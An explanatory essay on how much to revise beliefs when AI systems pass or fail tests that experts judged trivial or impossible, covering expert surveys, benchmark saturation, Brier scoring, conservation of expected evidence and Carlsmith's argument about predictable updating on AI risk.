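# How Much to Update When AI Passes Tests Experts Thought Trivial or Impossible

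## How expert expectations about AI are recorded and tested

People have made predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s, and those predictions have often been wrong. Some AI systems have done things that specialists thought were decades away, while others still fail at things a child can do. Anyone with views about AI then has to decide which ones to change and by how much.

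In a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would manage each of 39 tasks, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, by about 2050. In November 2026, Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and said he had found it by working with the company's AI model. The next day, the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone who had relied on the survey clearly has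 to change some belief. It is less clear whether they should revise the date they expect for the next such proof, the prospects for household robots, their trust in surveys of researchers, or all of these by different amounts.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A hypothesis is a claim whose truth the person is trying to judge, and evidence is anything they learn that bears on it. The prior is their credence in the hypothesis before they take the evidence into account, the posterior is their credence afterwards, and the update is the change from prior to posterior.

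Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes the size of the update. It is simplest in odds, where a credence of 25% becomes 1 to 3:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a man thinks there is a 25% chance that his neighbour is at home, and then he sees a light in her window. At this hour, the light is on 80% of the time when she is at home and 10% of the time when she is out. The likelihood ratio is 80/10 = 8, so the odds that she is at home rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and the posterior probability is 8/11, or about 73%.

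If the lamp runs on a timer, the light is equally probable whether or not she is at home. The ratio is then 1, so the man should not update, however well the light fits the idea that she is in. When people ask whether a result fits their hypothesis, they easily forget to ask how well it fits the alternative.

The light is good evidence that the neighbour is in tonight but poor evidence about next Tuesday. Similarly, a correct proof leaves almost no doubt that AI can help produce that proof, but the claim that AI will soon run whole research programmes needs its own prior and likelihood ratio. Probability theory also requires conservation of expected evidence, which means that a prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each is.

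### Benchmarks and their scores

Much of the evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Usually a tester gives the system every question, marks each answer right or wrong, and calculates the percentage of correct answers.

A system's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, uses pass@4, which credits a system for a question if any of four attempts succeeds, and pass^4, which requires all four to succeed. A system that answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently on every attempt, would score 99.8% on pass@4 and 41% on pass^4. A report that a system "passed" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the testers applied.

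Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that top systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, the best accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, against roughly 90% for human experts. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked.

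*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this idea. It divides the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance on a limited set of questions. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the models are tied and near 0 when they are clearly apart. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation, and older benchmarks did so more often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks put together by experts resisted saturation better.

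The count of 29 depends on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which they made to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. With scores of 94% and 90% on a 400-question test, their formula gives an index of about 0.80, which they label high. With all 400 questions counted, the same scores give about 0.01, which is at the bottom of the range they label low. When they counted every question across their whole set of benchmarks, the ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are. Five models that all do equally badly will have a high index too, a condition that Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, so a high index doesn't mean that the task is solved.

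### Putting expectations on record

A result can test expert opinion only if somebody wrote the opinion down beforehand, and these records vary a lot in quality. Public statements are the most common kind and the hardest to check. Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The prediction gives a date, but no probability and no test of what counts as powerful.

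A bet requires the parties to agree on a test, and it gives evidence about their credences. Suppose a woman risks $10 to win $30 if an AI system passes a certain exam by New Year. She breaks even at a credence of 25%, so if she is betting to make money, her credence is at least that high.

Prediction platforms do this on a larger scale. Metaculus pools the probabilities its users enter, and Manifold runs markets in which a contract's price serves as the probability. Sarma and colleagues credit such platforms with reacting faster than annual surveys and with a strong record on well-specified, short-term questions, but are more doubtful about distant ones. Traders dislike tying up money for decades, and a platform has to replace a vague target such as "human-level AI" with one narrow enough to verify. The narrower target is usually easier to achieve, which probably makes the forecast dates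 earlier.

In a forecasting tournament, organisers put the same questions to all participants and rank them by accuracy as the answers become known. Tournaments have identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. Some earned the label on Good Judgment Open, a continuous public tournament, but most earned it in earlier competitions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which their accuracy persisted over several years. Domain experts, by contrast, qualify through their knowledge of the subject. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured argument.

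Surveys reach more experts than tournaments do. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI publication venues, and 2,778, or 15%, responded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team has used almost identical questions in each round since 2016, pays respondents, and doesn't mention risk in the invitation, to avoid attracting mainly people who are worried about it. Each respondent considered four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each task, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The "27 years" for the mathematics problem is the point where the average curve crosses 50%.

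These numbers shift a lot with small changes in wording. A randomly chosen half of the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, and the other half estimated years for fixed probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 34 years away, while the second group put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to be unusually skilled at forecasting.

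Each round of that survey also draws a fresh set of respondents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question they had also answered nine months earlier, so any shift in their answers reflects a change of mind rather than a different sample.

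### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it did not. A forecaster who answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

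Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a person's real credence is q and they announce p, the score they should expect is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects their own uncertainty and doesn't depend on what they announce. The first is zero when they announce exactly what they believe and grows if they overstate or understate their confidence, which makes their expected score worse.

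One event is seldom enough to show that someone forecasts badly, since events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. Judges therefore average the score over many questions and check calibration, meaning whether events given a 5% chance happened about 5% of the time. Experts who answered one question about one mathematical problem have provided little data for either check.

Someone also has to decide whether the event happened. The mathematics task in the 2023 survey required a machine to solve a problem "without more input from humans". The mathematician who announced the Riemann proof says he worked on it with the AI model, so a strict judge could leave the question open even though the Lean community has certified the proof. Forecasts are also hard to judge when the test itself changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About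 the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best accuracy on the hard section of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, to be 14% in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems. The forecast was probably too low, but the benchmark's owners keep changing the questions, and a later set could give a lower figure.

### What "trivial" and "impossible" mean

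From here on, *trivial* means that experts were nearly sure beforehand that an AI system would pass a task, and *impossible* means that they were nearly sure it would fail. Both labels are specific to a date and a group of experts.

"Decades away" is a weaker claim than "impossible", because a forecast with a distant median date can still include a real chance of early arrival. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they also gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027. Averages also hide disagreement. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, while another, more doubtful quarter still put it at 30%.

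In everyday use, "trivial" and "impossible" are also ambiguous because a task can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives two examples. Few people can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but computers could do it in the 1950s. People can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, but software did not match them at it until the 2010s. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa.

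Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. Erdil adds that the pattern surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than ordinary ones. Almost everybody sees and walks well, so these tasks look easy, while mathematical talent varies enormously, so mathematics looks hard.

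*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave out the easy ones as dull and the hard ones as hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to look like a paradox. The essay also points out that tasks can quickly stop being hard for machines. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard task until deep learning transformed it around 2012.

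The objection holds against the paradox as a general law, but the paradox has done better than the experts in at least one comparison. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected a machine to install the electrical wiring in a new house after 17 years, a decade before one would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematical research early and jobs like plumbing late. The Lean community has since certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with AI, while Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) found that robots still had far to go with household work. This one success suggests that the difficulty of these tasks for humans misled the survey respondents, though it does not make the paradox a reliable forecasting rule.

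Judging a test by how hard it is for people can mislead when the task is easy, too. Stanford HAI also reported that AI could win a mathematical olympiad but had trouble telling the time. Several leading models fail a question in *Humanity's First Exam* about how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Someone who meets such a failure for the first time may conclude that the system understands nothing. A researcher who has already watched models misread clocks will have expected it, whichever theory of AI they favour, so their likelihood ratio is near 1 and they have little reason to update. Counting the mugs is easy for people, but it was a trivial test for AI only if experts had been nearly sure that the models would get it right.

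## What probability theory says about the size of an update

Conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a prior must equal the weighted average of the possible posteriors, takes two lines to derive. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, and let P(H | E) stand for the probability of H given E. Since E either turns up or doesn't,

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

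P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The first line is the law of total probability, and the second follows from applying the definition of conditional probability to each term. P(H | E) and P(H | not E) are the two possible posteriors, and their weights are the probabilities of getting the evidence and of not getting it.

The example of the man who wondered whether his neighbour was at home illustrates this. Before he looked, he had a 27.5% chance of seeing a light (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) and a 72.5% chance of seeing a dark window. The light raised his credence from 25% to 73%, and a dark window would have lowered it to 7%. Weighted by their chances, the 48-point rise and the 18-point fall cancel out, so he could not expect looking to make him more or less confident on average.

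Probabilists know this rule as the law of total expectation. They call a series of credences that obeys it a martingale, which means that the present value always equals the probability-weighted average of the possible next values. *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher, 1992) credits Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984 with the claim that rationality requires people's present credences to match the ones they expect to hold later. Van Fraassen called this the reflection principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the rule's other name, "conservation of expected evidence", in a 2007 essay of that title for general readers.

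### Three tests of one hypothesis

Suppose a woman assigns a probability of 0.30 to a broad claim, H: within five years, AI systems will run whole research projects without human help. She is about to learn how a current system did on one of three tasks.

The first is a well-known open problem in mathematics, which she thinks nearly impossible for the system. The second is copying figures from a report into a spreadsheet, which she thinks trivial. The third is deciphering an ancient script from a few surviving inscriptions. She thinks current systems could do this if enough text survived and no system could otherwise, and she puts the chance that enough survives at 1 in 20. The figures below are invented.

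| Task | Chance of a pass if H is true | Chance of a pass if H is false | Overall chance of a pass | Credence in H after a pass | Credence in H after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open problem ("impossible") | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Spreadsheet ("trivial") | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.962 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Ancient script | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the system solves the open problem, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4, and her odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a credence of 0.63. If it fails, the ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and her credence falls only to 0.27, because she expected a failure whether or not H was true.

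For the spreadsheet task, by contrast, a failure is more informative than a pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95 and raises her credence by less than a percentage point. A failure has a ratio of 0.01/0.05, which divides her odds by five and lowers her credence to 0.08. In terms of odds, failing the trivial task is slightly stronger evidence than succeeding at the impossible one.

These results depend heavily on probabilities that are hard to estimate. The fall to 0.08 assumes that the system has a 1% chance of failing if H is true and a 5% chance if H is false. If the woman remembers that capable systems often have odd gaps, she might raise the first figure to 4%, and then a failure would lower her probability of H only to 0.26. If she puts the chance of solving the open problem when H is false at 0.10 instead of 0.05, a solution raises her probability to 0.46 instead of 0.63.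 Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same result and reach very different probabilities because they disagree about what would have happened if H were false.

### Surprise and update

How surprising a result is depends on its overall probability beforehand, but the size of the update depends on how much the result's probability differs from one hypothesis to another. The woman would be most surprised by a failure at the spreadsheet (3.8%), then by a deciphered script (5%), and then by a solution to the open problem (9.5%). The failure would divide her odds on H by five, the script would not change them, and the solution would multiply them by four.

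The deciphered script would still move her from 5% confidence to certainty that enough of the text had survived. An observer astonished by a result has good reason to change some belief, but that belief may be about the task rather than about AI in general.

Surprise does put a ceiling on the update. Bayes' rule can be written as

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

and since P(E | H) can't be more than 1, the posterior can't be more than P(H)/P(E). The woman gave the spreadsheet pass a probability of 0.962, so it could not have taken her above 0.30/0.962, or about 0.31, whatever she believed about the link between spreadsheets and research. The same reasoning applied to "not H" shows that it could not have taken her below 0.27. A large update therefore needs a surprising result, but a surprising result doesn't guarantee a large update.

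All of this assumes that she has thought of the explanations that matter. *Update more slowly*, an essay on the website LessWrong, warns that weighing several hypotheses helps only if the right one is among them, and that the first explanations to come to mind tend to be those that save effort. If the woman has not considered that the system might have reproduced a solution to the open problem published in an obscure journal, her figure of 0.05 is too low and her update will be too large. Spending a few minutes looking for such explanations can change the likelihood ratio more than doing the arithmetic carefully.

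### What failures and silence are worth

A solution to the open problem has a 9.5% chance and would raise the woman's credence by 33 points. A failure has a 90.5% chance and would lower it by 3.5 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives the same number, as the theorem requires. Anyone who would raise a credence on a pass must therefore lower it on a failure. The drop is small when they expect the system to fail, but it can't be zero.

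Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with a 1631 account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches try to appear virtuous. People watching a single trial would hear only half of this reasoning, so the trick was hard to notice. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

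A sceptic about AI makes the same mistake if he would treat a failure at the mathematical olympiad as proof that machines can't reason, but a gold medal as proof that the olympiad doesn't need reasoning. An enthusiast makes it too if he counts every success as a step towards general intelligence and every failure as a bug that the next version will fix.

Each failure on a task like the open problem lowers the woman's probability for H only slightly, but the drops add up. If the results are independent once she knows whether H is true, about eight failures cancel one pass. Suppose a system attempts twenty such tasks and solves one. Her probability for H would be 0.63 if she heard only about the success and treated it as a single test, but 0.06 if she also counted the nineteen failures.

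People can also update too much when something doesn't happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses warnings that the next shipment of weapons to Ukraine could lead Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk of a nuclear strike and that none carries any risk. After three new types and no strike, the probability they give the 2% theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. People who say that the warnings have been refuted three times are updating far too much.

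AI companies publish their successes more readily than their failures, which complicates the count. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, considers evidence that can come in only one form. When he asks himself whether he is awake, he can look around and be sure that he is. He almost never manages this check in a dream, so he almost never gets the answer "asleep". The test is still good because the alternative to a "yes" is no answer, which is more common when he is asleep.

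The same applies to a company that has an even chance of trying the open problem and will announce only a success. The announcement is 10% probable if H is true and 2.5% probable if it is false, so the ratio is still 4 and the woman should still raise her probability for H to 0.63. If the company stays silent, she should lower it to 0.28, a slightly smaller drop than if she had learned of a failure.

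The announcement is much weaker evidence if the company picked the task after seeing the results. Suppose it tried twenty such tasks and would make an announcement if it had at least one success. The chance of at least one success is 99% if H is true and 64% if H is false, so the ratio is only about 1.5 and the woman should raise her probability for H from 0.30 to 0.40. Demski used to ignore arguments from people who had picked their evidence, and now thinks this wasted information. He advises working out how convincing the evidence would probably look after that much picking, and updating on the difference between this and what one actually sees.

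### Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applied the theorem to a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. After trying a newly released model, many people who had not worried that a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with human interests) might cause an existential catastrophe become much more worried. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But if they already expected AI to improve that fast, their earlier credence in such a catastrophe should already have reflected that progress.

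Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, then a future model. Suppose a man gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". After seeing the model, he would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so his credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the danger doesn't feel real to him while the model is far off, so he guesses 20% and 10% instead, which gives 18%. When the model comes out and is scary smart, as he expected, he is alarmed and jumps to 50%.

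A bettor could exploit this inconsistency. The man would agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. By his present reckoning, the ticket would then be worth $20. When the time comes, he values it at $50 and must hand it over for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

He found the same fault in his own work. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply that, once such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe soon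 afterwards.

The essay also uses a general limit on how likely a credence is to rise by a given factor. If a person's credence is now p, the chance that it will ever reach k times p is at most 1/k. To see why, call that chance r, and imagine freezing the credence when it first reaches kp. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of the final values is still p. The cases that reach kp contribute at least r × kp to that average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So r × kp is at most p, and r is at most 1/k.

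A person at 1% should therefore give no more than a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and no more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to someone who gives AI catastrophe less than one chance in a thousand because no leading journal has published the case for it. If that person thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper within a few years, and the paper would take them above 1%, then this possibility alone means their credence should already be above one in a thousand. The bound also applies to drops in confidence, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give no more than a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

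The bound constrains moderate credences only weakly. The woman in the earlier example, starting at 0.30, has at most an even chance of ever reaching 0.60, which is compatible with almost any view about future evidence. The bound is most useful for challenging very low credences, but people are also most likely to have produced those numbers without much thought.

### Whether to trust the later belief

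Carlsmith's argument needs more than the theorem, which covers only the posteriors that follow from a person's present probabilities by Bayes' rule. His argument is about what people will actually believe when they see the new model. Connecting the two requires something like van Fraassen's reflection principle, to which philosophers have found many counterexamples.

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, a reply to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) acknowledges that most counterexamples to the reflection principle resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Ulysses should not adopt beforehand the beliefs he expects to hold when he hears the song. Maher concludes that rationality does not require reflection, although in suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates it. Spohn (2023)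 treats it as well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

Carlsmith himself gives a similar case, in which a man with a phobia of flying knows that once he is on the plane he will think a crash much more probable. The man should not raise his estimate today. For AI, Carlsmith trusts his future self more than his present one, because the future self will have more data and will know what the abstract words refer to. He calls this a judgement call, and his argument depends on it. If a person foresees being at 50% when their present probabilities imply 20%, either the present figure is too low or the future reaction will be too strong, and the inconsistency alone doesn't show which. Carlsmith's argument works best against people who would, on reflection, endorse their future alarm.

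A more technical limit is that the theorem assumes people know which of the possible outcomes they have observed. *Updating for Externalists* reports an argument by Salow that, without this assumption, someone who follows the usual updating rule could design an experiment guaranteed to raise their credence in a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

Carlsmith also warns against using the bound to defend an old number. Suppose a woman who once said 0.00002% now thinks 20% is right. Under her earlier estimate, a rise that large had at most a one in a million chance of happening. But it is far more probable that her first number was badly wrong, and that she hadn't worked out what future evidence to expect when she chose it. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the best current estimate, rather than settling on a lower figure to stay consistent.

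### Why a credence may drift in one direction

The theorem requires only that a person's average expected future confidence equal their current confidence. They can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, though people often state the theorem as if it ruled this out. Demski gives the example of someone who already mostly believes a universal law. Each day without a counterexample should make them slightly more confident, and they can predict this rise almost as confidently as they believe the law. The small chance of a counterexample, which would destroy the belief at once, balances the likely rise.

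Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that questions with a deadline nearly always behave this way. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance each month of achieving some result, and the question is whether it will do so within a year. The right forecast is 46% at the start and 43% after a month without success, when eleven months remain. At the start, the forecaster had a 95% chance of having to lower the forecast by about three points and a 5% chance of having to raise it by 54, so the expected change was zero. A year of such forecasts looks like someone reluctantly accepting the evidence, although each forecast was correct at the time.

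Lewis argues that drift is normal even without a deadline. In his example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election some months before the vote. If Macron is going to win, the polls and news before the vote will probably favour him, so the forecaster should expect favourable news more often than not. Lewis supposes that good news raises the forecast to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%. For those figures to average 60%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad.

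If a hypothesis is true, its expected posterior can exceed its prior. In an example from Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a true hypothesis starts at 0.50 and has an expected posterior of 0.60. The gain doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the hypothesis here loses as much in expectation if it is false. In the open-problem example, the woman's expected credence after the test is 0.34 if H is true and 0.28 if it is false. Weighted by her prior credences of 0.30 and 0.70, these average to about 0.30.

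So people should expect evidence to move them, on average, towards the truth. It is often, but not always, likely to move them towards what they now think true. The woman thinks H is probably false, yet she is 96% sure that the spreadsheet test will move her slightly towards H. Even if H is true, the open problem has an 80% chance of moving her away from H, because the system will probably fail.

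Carlsmith takes a clearer case from the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, there will be a sign saying so a mile down the river. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. She therefore puts her chance of dying at 8% and is 80% sure that she will soon put it at 10%, although she thinks she will survive. Someone who expects very advanced AI this century and thinks it has a small chance of being disastrous is in a similar position. They should expect to grow more worried as the years pass and AI keeps advancing, and then less worried if the danger turns out to be small. But the predictable rise in the boat case is only two points, so the missing sign can't justify a jump to 50%.

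### "Just update all the way"

Some people think anyone whose credence keeps rising should jump to where it is heading. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* advises readers who can anticipate an update in a particular direction to make it now: "Once you know your destination, you are already there." Carlsmith mentions Connor Leahy's tweeted advice to "just update all the way, bro". Lewis quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a better Bayesian's beliefs follow a random walk while they watch other people update slowly in predictable directions.

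*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on LessWrong, gives a counterexample. Suppose a man believes that either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will first work out, at some random time, how to make it safe. Each month without a solution should make him slightly more pessimistic, and a proven solution would make him much less pessimistic. His credence in catastrophe may therefore rise for years even if he reasons correctly. If he extrapolated that rise to 100%, he would be ignoring the chance of a sharp fall, which balances the small monthly increases.

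Yudkowsky's advice does apply in some cases. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) discusses his remark that, after learning about a subject, he had sometimes realised that almost any specific fact about it would have moved his opinion the same way. A reader of the post suggests the planning fallacy as an example. People estimate how long a project will take as if nothing will go wrong, although they would admit if asked that something probably will. Any setback will lengthen their estimate, so they should lengthen it before they know which one it is.

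We can tell these cases apart by calculating the average. Suppose a man's credence is 0.30, and he is 90% sure that next year's models will raise it to 0.40. Even if it would otherwise fall to zero, his expected credence is 0.36, so 0.30 is too low. He should move now to the average of the outcomes he foresees, which may be below 0.40. If he is only 70% sure of reaching 0.40 and would otherwise drop to about 0.07, his average is 0.30 and he should stay there, although he still thinks a rise is more likely than a fall.

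A steady trend in someone's beliefs can also mean that they have already updated too far. A comment on the LessWrong post describes a person who hears that one acquaintance after another has come to believe a claim. Each conversion is some evidence, but if they all rest on the same technical argument, the listener is counting that argument several times. The right correction is then to undo part of the earlier updates, and jumping to the end of the trend would make the error worse. This could easily happen with AI, where a single result reaches one person through dozens of excited reports.

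Holding a view that the crowd later adopts also doesn't show much skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those the crowd slowly moves towards the forecaster, who appears to have been ahead of everyone. But the forecaster's average Brier score is worse than the crowd's, at 0.098 against 0.090, because the tenth event didn't happen.

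To show that someone really updates too slowly, Lewis would check their calibration over many questions. A slow updater's first forecasts may be well calibrated, but later ones will become more and more underconfident as evidence accumulates. Researchers can also test whether a large set of published forecasts moved more or less than Bayes' rule allows.

### Whether to make small updates often

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* (2024), Thomas Kwa argued that people who follow AI closely should often change their credence in catastrophe by a percentage point. In his simple model, a credence starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time, with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 100%. For any series of credences that obeys the theorem and ends in certainty, the squared changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence. Here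 that total is 0.25, and each step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, so the expected number of steps is 2,500. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, this means nearly five updates a week.

A reader named Lawrence objected that the expected number of steps depends almost entirely on their size. With steps of ten points, it is 25, not 2,500. He also described a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and who expects no warning. That person's credence falls by about a tenth of a point each week, and they would make a large update only if the catastrophe happened.

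The two then agreed in a joint statement that some reasonable models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. They thought Lawrence's model, which has no informative evidence before the end, almost never describes a sufficiently smart person, since news about AI arrives all the time. But they advised against trying to make weekly updates, because dwelling on individual news articles is a poor way to think about the question. Kwa's arithmetic shows that frequent small updates can be rational, but not that a person who makes few of them is wrong, unless one also knows what evidence they have seen.

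Data on real forecasters suggest that those who make small, frequent revisions tend to be more accurate. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people's forecasts on 481 questions, mainly about geopolitics, from a four-year tournament. They measured how often and by how much each person revised forecasts on half of the questions, then used these habits to predict accuracy on the other half. People who made small, frequent revisions scored about half a standard deviation better than average, while those who made large, infrequent ones scored about half a standard deviation worse. Superforecasters, whom the researchers analysed separately, made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample.

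Small revisions and frequent revisions seem to help for different reasons. People who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no better than others but had clearly better final forecasts, presumably because they kept up with the news. Small revisions are therefore mostly a sign of a good first forecast, and someone whose first forecast was bad would gain nothing by keeping their revisions small.

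Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with each revision made larger or smaller. Making every revision 20 to 30% larger improved the final Brier scores by only about 0.3%. As a group, these forecasters were updating by nearly the right amount on questions that typically lasted about three months.

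## Results that had been given almost no probability

A habit of small, frequent revisions is little help to someone who learns of a result they had almost ruled out. Bayes' rule allows a large update from a very low credence. If someone gives a hypothesis one chance in a million, six independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 in its favor, will bring them to about even odds. But because the rule multiplies the prior, a prior of exactly zero stays at zero however strong the evidence.

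Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed a ban on credences of zero. He called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Lindley exempted matters of logic, so once a careful calculation has established the millionth digit of π, a person can give the other nine digits a probability of zero. The exemption covers the truth of the Riemann hypothesis but not whether a machine would help to prove it by 2026, so no expert should have put the chance of such help at zero.

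Few people would explicitly give a possibility zero probability, but they can do so implicitly by making an assumption that rules it out. Lindley imagines a scientist who is certain that a sequence of 0s and 1s behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred 0s in a row, this scientist still gives an even chance to a 1, because the assumption gave a biased coin no probability. A second scientist allows for bias and so learns from the run of 0s, but if the digits strictly alternate, this scientist will keep giving about even odds for the next one. A third, who lets each digit depend on the one before, can predict the alternation but not an endlessly repeated 011.

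Lindley advises working with a simple model if it seems very probable, but being ready to abandon it when unexpected data arrive. He also points out that if one scientist gives something zero probability and another thinks it might happen, no experiment can bring them to agreement.

### Whether the event happened

A report of a result that seemed nearly impossible may be wrong. A grader may have made a mistake, a person may have supplied the key step, or the system's training data may have included the answers (contamination).

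Suppose an observer thinks an AI system has a 1% chance of genuinely passing a test. Genuine passes are always reported, but 2% of cases without one also produce a false report. In 10,000 cases, there would be 100 genuine passes and 9,900 cases without one, which would produce 198 false reports. Of the 298 reports, 100 would be true, so after reading one the observer should be about 34% confident that the system passed.

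A machine-checked proof might have a false-report rate of 0.01%, because a computer that checks every step rules out most of the usual errors. The 9,900 cases would then produce about one false report, and the observer should be 99% confident. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the computer's language is the one they care about, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

The false-report rate matters only relative to the prior. An observer who had given the pass a 0.1% probability instead of 1% would be 5% confident after the first kind of report and 91% confident after the second. A check good enough for a routine benchmark score can therefore be much too weak for a result that almost nobody expected. With the original 1% prior, two independent reports of the first kind would make the observer 96% confident.

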